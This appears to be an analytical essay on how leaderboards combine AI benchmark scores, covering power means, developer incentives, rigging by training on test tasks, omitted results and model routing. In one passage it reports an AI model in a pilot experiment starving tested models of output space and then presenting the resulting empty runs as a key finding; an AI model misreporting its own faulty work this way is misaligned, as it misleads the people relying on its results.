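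A single ability score still lets strengths offset weaknesses. If two tests have the same difficulty and the same slope, the textbook version of the fit gives a model that scores 88 and 50 the same ability as one that scores 69 on both, because only the sum matters. If the slopes differ, the sum is weighted by them, and their ratio determines how many points on one test make up for a point lost on the other. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Astra trailed by 164 to 167. Its record 170 in mathematics helped put it ahead overall.

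Epoch also tests models on work that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. People grade the results by hand against a list of what they would expect from an employee. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Newer versions of both came out the next month. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index.

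Anyone who wanted this kind of work done would therefore have been wrong to infer equal ability from equal index scores, or improvement from a higher score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, so both companies' models had gained roughly eight to ten points. On the hand-graded work, Anthropic's average rose by 17 points and OpenAI's did not rise at all. The two rounds may not match exactly, but differences in grading would have to be large, and favour one company, to explain that contrast.

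Epoch's index doesn't average accuracies, so averaging them can't explain the 17-point gap. Reducing each model to one number may explain part of it, since two models can reach the same estimated ability with different strengths. GPT-6.2 Astra does seem uneven. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and software engineering, yet they call it bad at software engineering.

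Another explanation is that the benchmarks leave out much of what the work requires. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for them. Epoch's tasks also require models to gather context and use judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. A test with a single correct answer would be unlikely to reveal this kind of error.

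These explanations call for different remedies. If GPT-6.2 Astra already trailed on the benchmarks most similar to Epoch's work, publishing each benchmark's results separately would have revealed the weakness. If it tied with Fable 5.2 on those too, no way of combining the scores could have revealed it. Part of the gap may also be chance or disagreement about grading, since hand-graded tasks are expensive and therefore few. The published totals alone cannot separate these causes.

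The hand-graded score is itself an average, with the usual limitations. Hong and colleagues stress that 65% still means a failed task, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work. The score also doesn't mean that a model is 65% of the way to doing the job, since it may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. Epoch also removed a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. Suppose a model scores 100% on that task and 65% on each of five others. Its average is 71% with the charting task and 65% without it, so removing the task it does best lowers its average.

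### How large a gap a high average can hide

A mean near 100 puts some limit on how bad the worst result can be, but the limit is weaker than it looks. If a test has a weight of w in a total of M out of 100, the lowest score a model can have on it is

lowest possible score = 100 − (100 − M) / w

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The model reaches this limit when it has full marks on everything else.

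| Total | Lowest possible score on a test with 10% of the weight | Lowest possible score on a test with 5% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 95 | 50 | 0 |
| 98 | 80 | 60 |
| 99 | 90 | 80 |

On the AGI Score, a model could therefore reach 90% and still be unable to store a single new memory. GPT-5 could gain 33 more points without gaining that ability. Hendrycks and colleagues say a model has reached AGI at 100%, the only score that rules out a gap in every domain. Strengths can't offset weaknesses under the definition itself, but they can in any score below 100%. Reading 90% as nine-tenths of the way to AGI assumes that the last tenth is like the rest.

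On the current Intelligence Index, a model could fail every task on GDP.pdf and still score 95. This is unlikely at present, because the leading models' totals are far below 95 and GDP.pdf is hard for all of them (the best score in October was 33%). It is also a worst case, since a model with full marks on eight tests would probably do reasonably well on the ninth. But abilities do not always improve together. GPT-5, for example, got full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage.

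The formula puts no limit on gaps in abilities that the suite never tests, so a leaderboard that keeps its saturated tests can approach 100 while such gaps remain. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who had used Fable 5.2 extensively before its release, considers it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but still well behind people in some important areas. Its weak points used to be simple errors and invented facts. Mollick finds the remaining ones harder to describe, which will also make it harder to write tests for them.

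## What does an average reward developers for improving?

Developers use leaderboard results to attract customers and investors, so the rule for combining scores can affect what they work on. A plain average counts a point the same on every test, so a developer who wants the highest average should work on whichever tests make points easiest to gain, whether or not that fixes the model's worst weakness.

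A plain average rewards a point gained on a weakness as much as a point gained on a strength. Model A from the first example scores 96, 95, 94 and 35. If a month of work could raise either the fourth score by 10 points or each of the other three by 4, the first option would add 2.5 points to the average and the second would add 3, so the developer would do better to leave the weakness alone. (The geometric mean would be higher with the first option, at 78.8 against 76.3.) If the same month could raise the fourth score by 15 points, working on the weakness would raise the plain average more. That is quite possible, because a low score leaves more room for improvement.

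### Benchmark weights as a contract

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, analyse this incentive with an economic model of jobs with several tasks. If an employer pays for measured results, employees put more effort into whatever raises the measure easily. Here the employer is the benchmark designer, who publishes a weight for each question. The employee is an AI developer, who decides how much to spend on pretraining (the first, general stage of training), fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The developer wants a high score but dislikes cost and risk, since an expensive training run may fail.

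Three quantities determine the best weight for a question. Welfare, w, is how much society values better performance on it. Improvability, x, is how strongly performance responds to the incentive. Variance, s, is how much the result varies by chance when the effort stays the same. If work on one question doesn't affect the others, the formulas are

expected gain = x × v

best weight = w × x / (x + r × s)

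where v is the question's weight and r is the developer's aversion to risk. The best weights maximise the social value of the improvements minus the costs of effort and risk. In practice one activity can improve many questions at once, so the full version, v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw, replaces x and s with matrices that record these connections.

Under equal weights, the gain on each question is proportional to its improvability, regardless of how much society values it. Suppose r × s is 1 for each of two skills. Society values the second skill three times as much as the first, but the first is four times as easy to improve.

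| | Value | Improvability | Gain with both weights at 1 | Best weight | Gain with best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First skill | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Second skill | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If both skills must have the same weight, the best weight is 1. Separate weights increase the net benefit by 10%, mostly by moving effort to the second skill. The first skill still improves more because it takes much less effort to improve.

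Without noise, the best weights would equal the skills' social values, however hard each skill was to improve. With noise, a skill that is hard to improve gets less weight than its value alone would justify. The formula therefore gives no reason to favour difficult skills. Equal weights can be right when the skills are equally valuable and the noise is small, even though developers will then improve the easiest skills most.

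Haupt and colleagues also extend the model to two developers competing for a prize. The formula is the same, except that a constant that depends on the contest replaces r. If the prize is large enough, this constant becomes negative, and noisy or hard-to-improve questions get extra weight, because the developers would otherwise put too much effort into a contest that only one can win. A leaderboard's best weights may therefore depend on how valuable first place is, which the people running it don't control.

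### Measuring the three quantities

To estimate these quantities, Haupt and colleagues used questions from OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice tests that includes MMLU. For welfare, they used a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they would like AI to do and where they wanted people to stay involved, and had an AI model match test questions to work activities. Only 6% of the matches, weighted by relevance, were to activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an assistant. In a sample of 317 questions, each of the 52 mathematics questions scored lower on both measures of what workers wanted than at least one general-knowledge question. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that this test of value is narrow because it leaves out students, scientists and consumers.

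To measure improvability, the researchers compared versions of a small model that had received different amounts of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve performance on 50.3% of the questions, reinforcement learning on 35.4% and pretraining on 14.3%. The median cost for questions in the pretraining group was 29 times that in the fine-tuning group. Across all questions, a 10% improvement cost about $385 at the tenth percentile and $36,000 at the ninetieth, so a developer rewarded only for the total score would have a strong reason to focus on the questions that are cheaper to improve.

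Haupt and colleagues conclude that equal weights would steer developers towards questions where fine-tuning improves scores, at the expense of those that need more pretraining. That prediction seems right, but by their own formula the shift is a fault only if society values the neglected questions enough to justify the cost of improving on them.

The variance estimates came from training an even smaller model eight times, changing only the random starting conditions. After adjusting for difficulty, HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short passages, was about three times as noisy as MMLU. The models in both experiments were far smaller than today's leading ones. The paper shows what a leaderboard maintainer would need to know to choose weights by their effect on developers, but it doesn't calculate a final set of weights.

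### How many tests must a developer rig?

Developers can also raise a score without improving the underlying skill, by training on the test questions. In their study of rigging, Gordienko and colleagues treat each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. Training on a task then resembles bribing a voter to move one candidate up the ballot while leaving the others in the same order. The bribe is the same however far the candidate moves, so a developer who cheats has no reason to aim below first place on that ballot. This analogy is exact for rules that use only rankings, such as the Borda count. For the mean, the researchers work out directly how many tasks a developer must train on to top the leaderboard.

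The best strategy under the mean is to start with the tasks that have the most headroom. If G₁ is the largest possible gain on any task, G₂ the next largest and so on, the developer needs the smallest k for which

G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ n × D

where n is the number of tasks and D is how far the model's average is behind the leader's. Suppose that a developer wants to overtake the leader on a suite of five tests and can raise any score to 100 by training on that test.

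| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 94 | 90 | 84 | 80 | 72 | 84 |
| Developer's model | 90 | 85 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 69 |
| Headroom | 10 | 15 | 30 | 40 | 60 | |

The averages are 15 points apart, so the developer needs 75 more points across the five tests. Training on Test 5 would add 60 points and training on Test 4 another 40, which is enough to win. Training on the three strongest tests would add only 55. A developer who cheats therefore starts with the tests on which the model did worst. The published scores then suggest that the developer has fixed those weaknesses, although the model may have learned only the answers.

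Under mean win rate, a developer has to rig more tests to catch the leader. Suppose ten models take five tests, and on every test the leader comes first and the developer's model fifth. Counting a win each time a model beats another on a test, the leader has 45 wins and the developer's model has 25. Training on one test moves the developer's model to first place on it, which gives the model four more wins and takes one from the leader, so the gap closes by five. The developer must rig four of the five tests to draw level.

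Gordienko and colleagues did the same calculation for real leaderboards, treating each model in turn as the one to promote. They used HELM's results for 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and the Open LLM Leaderboard's results for 4,507 models on 24 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the median number of tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place.

| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
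|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

A rule that ignores margins isn't necessarily hard to rig. Under pairwise majority, rigging half the tasks is always enough, because no rival can beat a model on a majority of tasks if that model comes first on half of them. On BIG-Bench Hard, this makes pairwise majority slightly easier to rig than the mean.

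The medians for all models include many weak ones that nobody would expect to reach first place. Among the quarter of models with the highest averages, developers would have to rig a median of 6.5 MMLU subjects (11%) to reach first place when models are ranked by mean score, and 21 (37%) when they are ranked by mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard, the medians were 9 tasks (38%) and 18 tasks (75%), respectively. A developer already near the top therefore needs far less rigging than the full table suggests, especially when the ranking uses mean scores.

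The mean is weak partly because a few tasks offer unusually large gains. On MMLU, the typical developer who chose the tasks with the largest gains needed only 57% as many tasks as if every task had offered an average gain. Under mean win rate the figure was 90%, so choosing tasks carefully helped much less. The difference was smaller on BIG-Bench Hard, with 81% under the mean and 92% under mean win rate.

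All these numbers rest on assumptions that favour a developer who cheats: a trained task always scores 100%, no other score falls, and rivals do nothing in response. Training on leaked questions may raise a score only partly and make the model worse at other things. The main calculation also treats every task as the same amount of work. When the researchers instead measured the work for each subject by its number of questions, the typical developer had to train on 16% of MMLU's questions under the mean and 60% under mean win rate, so the gap between the two methods remained.

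In theory, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to target under mean win rate can be extremely slow on large leaderboards. In practice, this offers little protection, since a laptop finished all the study's calculations in about two hours. A leaderboard maintainer who worries mainly about training on the tests still has a good reason to use mean win rate, despite its other defects.

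### When every developer prepares for the test

Developers can gain an advantage without the actual questions by training on similar material in the same format, which few leaderboards forbid. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) model this as a contest in which each developer's reward depends on rank and extra preparation costs money. They prove that such contests generally have no stable outcome. Suppose the better model's developer prepares just enough to stay ahead. The runner-up then gains nothing from preparing and stops. The leader can now save money by stopping too, but that gives the runner-up a reason to start again.

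They propose training every model on the same small amount of material for the task before testing it. Further preparation then adds little. In a case study of one benchmark, after 3,000 such training steps, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to change the ranking. The tester must be able to train the models, which limits the method's use for commercial models that outsiders can't modify.

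Testers can also keep the tests secret. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, shows that a fixed, published set of tasks gives developers no reason to improve at anything outside it. If the tester draws tasks at random from a private collection, developers do best by preparing for everything they think might appear. Random draws add chance error to the scores, and halving that error takes about four times as many tasks. Developers also learn more about the collection from each task used. If there are 1,000 relevant tasks and the tester reveals ten a week, the paper's upper limit on the resulting harm reaches 9% of its maximum after ten weeks and 50% after a hundred.

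A developer may also try to influence the benchmark itself. In the economic model of AI testing in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), firms gain from shifting weight towards items they already do well on, and they gain more when scores matter more for sales or regulation. Adding more tests similar to those items has much the same effect as changing the published weights.

If all developers follow the same ranking, their models may also become more alike. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) studies leaderboards based on people's preferences. It cites a result by Donahue and Raghavan that ordinary win rates can encourage this similarity, while some weighted win rates can encourage specialisation.

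Developers have reasons to distort their results, but how much they do so is less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind Epoch's index, compared models' estimated abilities on nine benchmarks that developers had optimised for and ten that they had not. It found no statistically significant evidence of optimisation or strategic reporting. With so few benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect, but the result is a reason not to assume that every high score is inflated.

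### Leaving out bad results

A developer who can choose which results to report may be able to raise a model's average without improving the model. In the earlier example, a model with win rates of 90%, 90% and zero took the lead once its developer left out the zero. To reach the same average by fixing the weakness, the developer would have had to raise the third win rate to 90%.

If an average M over n tests skips missing results, leaving out a score of x changes it by (M − x) / (n − 1), so hiding any below-average result raises the average. Another result may then fall below the new average, and a developer could keep hiding results this way until only the model's best one is left.

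Developers can also hide whole versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes on their answers, and found that one provider had tested 27 private variants before making one public. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest measured score would on average be about two standard errors above their true score, just by luck.

Still, a missing score doesn't prove that a developer is hiding a weakness. Lin and Lin found developer-reported scores for only 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs in their collection. Developers of the leading models often skip saturated tests such as MMLU, on which the Indian models in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* get some of their strongest results. Counting missing scores as zero would remove the reward for hiding failures but would also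 penalise strong models whose developers skip easy tests.

The cleanest solution to missing scores is for the leaderboard to run every test itself and rank only models with complete results. Where that isn't possible, it can publish the range in which a model's average could fall. A model with 90, 90 and a missing third score has an average between 60 and 93.3, so it could rank above or below a rival with 80 on every test. Dropping every incomplete benchmark would waste useful evidence. When Lin and Lin used all the suitable benchmarks in their collection instead of ten selected ones, the correlation between their ranking and the rankings on benchmarks left out of the calculation rose from 0.80 to 0.84.

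### Ranking models that took different tests

Leaving missing scores out of the average can also disadvantage a model that has taken only hard tests. Suppose Model R scores 50 on a hard test and has no other result, while Model S scores 45 on the same test and 95 on an easy one. S has the higher average, 70 to 50, although R did better on the only test they both took.

Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2025), in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, avoid this by comparing models only on questions that both have answered. They use the Plackett-Luce model, a statistical method for combining partial rankings. It assigns each model a strength γ, so that

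chance that R beats S = γ_R / (γ_R + γ_S)

and a computer finds the strengths that best explain all the observed comparisons. R and S need not have taken the same tests if enough other models link their results.

On the first Open LLM Leaderboard, this method's ranking agreed with the ranking by mean score at a Kendall's τ of 0.99. The figure was 0.88 on HELM and 0.64 on LMMs-Eval, a patchier collection of tests for models that handle images and text, where the Borda count reached only 0.08. The rankings stayed stable even after the researchers removed 95% of the results. But the researchers judged success by agreement with the mean, for lack of a better standard, so these figures measure how well the method reproduces an average from partial data, not whether it deals better with weaknesses.

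Plackett-Luce offers little when no results are missing. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) found that it did not beat plain mean scores at predicting rankings from small sets of questions that every model had answered.

Ghosh and colleagues also removed results at random, whereas a developer who hides failures removes the worst ones. If the model with win rates of 90%, 90% and zero never reports its third result, Plackett-Luce can use only the model's two good results and can't detect the failure. Statistical methods can correct for models having taken different tests, but a leaderboard that accepts developers' own reports still has to require the results they would rather omit.

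## When is an average the right summary?

Suppose a company has 1,000 small tasks for an AI model, 250 of each kind covered by the four tests in the first example. The tasks don't depend on one another, and every failure costs the company the same. Model A, with scores of 96, 95, 94 and 35, should complete about 800 of them. Model B, with three 80s and a 78, should complete about 795. Those totals are the models' mean accuracies, 80.0% and 79.5%, multiplied by the 1,000 tasks.

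More generally, if a share p_j of a user's tasks is of kind j, and a model succeeds on a share x_j of that kind, then

expected success rate = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

With equal shares, this is the plain mean. For this company, letting strengths offset weaknesses is correct because one more success on the first kind of task makes up for one more failure on the fourth. A stricter rule, such as ranking models by their lowest score, could lead to a worse choice. It would rank a model that scores 62 on every test above one that scores 95, 95, 95 and 60, even though the second model would complete about 240 more of the 1,000 tasks.

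If some failures cost more than others, the user should multiply each share by the cost of a failure on that kind of task. A kind of task that comes up twice as often, or costs twice as much to get wrong, deserves twice the weight. (These weights describe one user's needs, whereas the welfare weights in the contract model are meant to steer developers.)

Model A's narrow lead depends heavily on the mix of tasks and how bad each failure is. If the first three kinds of task split the rest of the work equally, A leads only while the fourth kind makes up less than 26% of the work. If all four kinds have equal shares, A leads only while a failure on the fourth kind is less than about 5% worse than a failure on the others. A leaderboard's tests are unlikely to match anyone's work that closely, since the people who run it often pick tests for other reasons, such as how well they separate the leading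 models.

The argument also applies only to raw accuracy. A mean win rate of 75% doesn't mean that a model completes 75% of anyone's tasks, and a normalised average can't be read that way either. If the tests are multiple-choice, even raw accuracy includes lucky guesses, so it overstates how often the model would succeed for a user who needs written answers.

### Jobs that need every skill

Now suppose that every job needs all four skills in turn, and one failure spoils it. If failures at different steps are independent, the chance of finishing a job is the product of the scores, written as fractions of one:

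P = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

Model A finishes 30% of such jobs (0.96 × 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.35) and Model B finishes 40%, although A has the higher mean score.

The geometric mean is the nth root of this product, so it always ranks models in the same order as the product does. A's geometric mean is 74.0, which means that a model with that success rate at every step would finish as many jobs as A does.

The more even model doesn't always finish more chained jobs. If each job uses the first three skills twice and the fourth once, A finishes 26% of jobs and B only 20%, because B has a one-in-five chance of failing at each of the six steps that use the first three skills. The number of times a job uses a skill acts as that skill's weight in the geometric mean.

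Independence matters too. With the same four scores, the share of finished jobs depends on whether a model's failures fall on the same jobs.

| Where a model's failures fall | Share of jobs finished | Model A | Model B | Ranks models like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never two on the same job | 100% minus all the failure rates | 20% | 18% | Arithmetic mean |
| Independently | Product of the scores | 30% | 40% | Geometric mean |
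| On the same jobs as far as possible | Lowest score | 35% | 78% | Lowest score |

A is ahead again in the first row, which requires failure rates that add up to no more than 100%, but that row is probably the least realistic. A confusing or unusual job tends to cause trouble at several steps, so most chained work should fall somewhere between the second and third rows, and B is ahead in both. Benchmark scores alone can't settle this, because they don't show whether a model that fails one step of a job would also have failed the next.

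### Sending each task to a different model

For a user who can send each task to a different model, only the best available score on each kind of task matters. With A and B, those scores are 96, 95, 94 and 78, which average 90.8. A's weakness on the fourth test doesn't affect this user, who can send those tasks to B.

The average is a poor guide to which model to add next. A third model that scores 80 on every test has the same mean as A but would raise the pair's result by only half a point. A specialist that scores 99 on the fourth test and zero on the others would raise the result by more than five points, to 96, even though its mean of about 25 would put it last on most leaderboards.

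How much users could gain in practice depends on how finely they can divide the work. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) looked at choosing a model for each benchmark. It compared six models on 14 benchmarks, with each score expressed as a percentage of the best on that benchmark. The best single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 97.6%, so choosing the best model each time would add only 2.4 points. Using just Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would achieve the whole gain. However, the benchmarks came from OpenAI's launch table, and four of the six models were OpenAI's, so the comparison may understate what other models could add.

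Choosing a model for each question offers more room for improvement. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times on each question of 16 benchmarks, covering coding, reasoning, medicine and other fields. They then estimated the accuracy of an oracle, an imaginary selector that picks the model most likely to get each question right. Picking the model with the best observed results would have rewarded lucky runs, so they corrected for that. The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%, and the oracle averaged 88.8%.

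Fowler and colleagues describe this as a 54% cut in errors, which is the average of 16 separate percentage cuts. The average error rate fell from 17.6% to 11.2%, a cut of 36%. Nearly saturated benchmarks push the 54% figure up. On a C++ coding test, accuracy rose from 95.1% to 99.3%, which removed 86% of the errors. Accuracy rose more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 40.8% to 49.0%, but this removed only 14% of the errors.

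The study's subtitle gives a larger figure, that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. That figure is based on ten tries per model at each question, or 210 answers in all, and assumes a perfect judge that picks out a right answer for free. The study also found that an oracle could match the best model's accuracy for 85% less, which may matter more to a business than a few extra points of accuracy.

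No such oracle exists. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that choosing among models can never get past the questions that all of them fail:

highest possible accuracy = 100% − share of questions that every model gets wrong

The best of 67 models solved 83.6% of 330 mathematics problems. Since 5.2% were solved by none of them, a perfect choice of model for each problem would have raised the score to 94.8%. Routers, the programs that choose a model for each question, fell far short of perfect choice in a test with 15 models. The best model scored 92.3%, and perfect choice would have scored 96.7%. A trained router captured about 9% of the possible gain, too little to distinguish from zero, and two more elaborate routers did worse than always using the best model. When Chen asked a language model to choose, it sent every question to the same overall favourite.

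Some of the apparent gain on multiple-choice tests also comes from guessing. If 52 models all guessed at a four-choice question, the chance of all of them being wrong would be less than one in a million. Chen found no science question that all 52 models missed in multiple-choice form. When a smaller set of models had to write their own answers, about 13% of the questions received no correct answer.

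The evidence on routers is mixed. *Scalable Prompt Routing via Fine-Grained Latent Task Discovery* (2026) confirms that ordinary routers struggle to beat strong single models, but it also presents a router, based on much narrower types of task, that did best overall on ten benchmarks. A user who already knows the type of each task doesn't need a sophisticated router. For example, a company can send all its translation tasks to the model that translates best.

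### One ability, or a total defined by its parts

There is another argument for averaging that doesn't depend on how anyone uses the model. Suppose that all the benchmarks reflect a single underlying ability, so that

score on benchmark j = constant_j + b_j × ability + error_j

where b_j is how strongly the benchmark responds to the ability. The error covers chance, faulty questions and quirks of the test. If the errors are unrelated and equally large, averaging n benchmarks cuts the typical error by a factor of √n, so nine benchmarks have a third of the error of one. Kearns makes this case for measuring mathematical reasoning: individual tests have faults, but many of them together should give a better estimate. A low result on one test would then mostly be error, and penalising it heavily would make the estimate worse.

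Averaging reduces error less when the tests share faults. If the errors of any two tests have a correlation of 0.2, the average of nine tests has 54% of the error of a single test, compared with 33% if the errors were uncorrelated, and adding more tests can't bring it below 45%. The answer format is one likely source of shared error. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that a multiple-choice test of whether models refuse requests produced rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of free-response tests of refusal.

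Even when all the tests measure one ability and their errors are unrelated, the plain mean is usually not the best estimate of that ability. The best weight for each test is proportional to b_j, which is how strongly its score depends on the ability, divided by the variance of its error, so noisy tests count for less. These statistical weights also set how much a high score on one test offsets a low score on another, so nobody has to decide how much a weakness should matter.

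In a cost-of-living index, by contrast, rent and bread are parts of the cost of living, not measurements of a hidden quantity. They belong in the index because households pay for both, even if the two prices never move together. If only rent rises, the increase is a real change in the cost of living, not an error to average away. The weights need their own justification, and here they come from what households spend.

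*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) draws the two cases as diagrams, with arrows running from an ability to the scores in one and from the scores to a total in the other. A leaderboard's keeper can tell which case applies by considering what would happen if a test were removed. The estimate would become less precise if the tests all measure one ability, but the total would change its meaning if the tests define it. The AGI Score is the second kind. Its definition requires memory, so GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage is a real gap rather than a noisy reading of its general ability.

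Assuming a single ability still leaves some choices about weights. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that, in the method behind Epoch's index, splitting a benchmark in half would effectively double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

### How much does one dimension explain?

Researchers test for a common ability by looking at how scores vary together. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for the most variation between models. With ten unrelated benchmarks and plenty of models, this sum would account for little more than 10% of it. In tests of people, it typically accounts for 40 to 60%.

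For AI models the share is often higher. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used a related method on 156 models and ten benchmarks and found 75%. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%, with two further dimensions also distinguishable from chance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used benchmarks created since 2023, found only about half.

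These figures support averaging as a rough measure of overall strength, but the rest of the variation isn't necessarily noise. If one dimension explains 75% of the variation on a benchmark, a model's score will typically be half a standard deviation away from what that dimension predicts. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is ten points, enough to change which model a user should pick for that kind of work.

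The choice of models also inflates the shares. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and warns that comparing models released far apart in time raises such figures. Almost any benchmark will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019, even if the same benchmarks would rank two models released last month differently. Krakauer found that the leading dimension's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those from late 2024 onwards. That might mean models are becoming more specialised, but the last group had only four models, too few to test this. With four models, the share can't be lower than a third whatever their scores.

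Other results show real differences in particular skills. Haznitrama and colleagues tested at most ten models on picture puzzles that require abstract reasoning, and the results were almost unrelated to the models' averages on standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09). *DEPART* (2026), which compares models across languages, found that overall strength accounted for two-thirds of the variation on tests of language understanding. On reasoning tests, a model's overall strength typically differed from the average by about 6 points, but its result on a particular benchmark was typically about 12 points away from what its overall strength would predict. An average would therefore summarize the language-understanding tests reasonably well but the reasoning tests poorly.

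Hardy and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 models from the second Open LLM Leaderboard. Their preferred structure had one general ability plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Training models to follow instructions was associated with a higher score on the instruction-following factor and a lower one on the factor for MuSR's long reasoning puzzles, so at least some of these factors seem to reflect real effects of training. Ranking the models by estimated general ability produced an order that correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% for general ability.

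That reshuffle shows that a high place in the average is weak evidence of a high place in general ability. It doesn't prove that the average was wrong, because the estimate of general ability leaves out skills specific to one benchmark, and a user may want those skills. Estimates of general ability also contain error. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) put their reliability at 0.789 on Hugging Face's normalised scores, so about a fifth of the variation in the estimates was error.

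Finding a strong common dimension also doesn't tell us what causes it. Kearns argues that it mostly reflects model size. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" explanation, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on many of them at once because customers want them all.

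In the deep world, an average should predict performance on a new kind of task well, but in the contingent world it does so only if developers have also worked on that kind of task. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in the second-largest dimension of its data. Models that score high on this dimension tend to do well on agent tasks and less well on vision and advanced mathematics. Several Claude models score highest, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. This dimension was only borderline significant, so it is still an open question which world we are in.

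### Users who want different things

Even if we knew every model's abilities perfectly, no single ranking would suit everyone. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) borrow the economist's idea of a utility function, a rule for how much each property of a good is worth to a particular person. One user may prefer a large model with 95% accuracy, while another prefers a smaller one with 90% that runs faster and costs less. Their extreme case is GPT-3, which set records on several tests but was too big for most researchers to run. A model can therefore top a leaderboard and have no value to some of the leaderboard's readers.

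They conclude that no ranking can satisfy everyone. They want leaderboards to require figures for size, speed and energy use, and to let each user set the weights and filter out unsuitable models. If a group of users has similar needs, a leaderboard could estimate shared weights by asking what they would pay for an improvement. Programmers of multiplayer games, for example, would probably pay a lot for shorter delays. A leaderboard could also infer the weights from the models people use, although companies seldom publish that information.

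The argument also applies to the benchmarks themselves. A user who spends 20% of their work on the fourth kind of task should choose Model A, and one who spends 30% on it should choose Model B, if both divide the rest equally among the other three kinds. Users will agree only when one model is at least as good as the other on everything that any of them cares about.

Adjustable weights solve the problem only for users whose tasks are separate. Users whose tasks form a chain, where every step must succeed, need the product of the scores. No fixed set of weights in an average can reproduce the product's ranking in general, because a one-point gain raises the product by a larger proportion when the score is low.

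## What do stricter means and minimum scores offer, and what do they cost?

A user whose jobs need every skill in turn does best to rank models by the product of their scores, which gives the same order as the geometric mean. That mean belongs to the power means, a family of averages with one parameter, p. For n scores, all above zero,

M_p = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. At p = 0 the exponent 1/p is undefined, but the result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches zero, so mathematicians define the p = 0 case as the geometric mean. As p falls towards minus infinity, the lowest score dominates the sum and the result approaches that score. Lowering p lowers a model's result unless all its scores are equal, in which case the result stays the same.

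The formula also gives the exchange rate. The total stays the same only if the sum of the powers stays the same. Each point lost on test j changes its term by about p × x_j^(p−1), and each point gained on test r changes the other term by about p × x_r^(p−1). Dividing the first by the second gives the number of points on r that make up for one lost point on j:

exchange rate = (x_r / x_j)^(1 − p)

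At p = 1, the rate is always one. At any lower p, the rate is above one when j is the weaker test and below one when j is the stronger. Suppose a model scores 90, 90 and 30.

| p | Mean | Total | Points on a 90 that offset one lost on the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 70.0 | 1 |
| 0 | Geometric | 62.4 | 3 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 54.0 | 9 |
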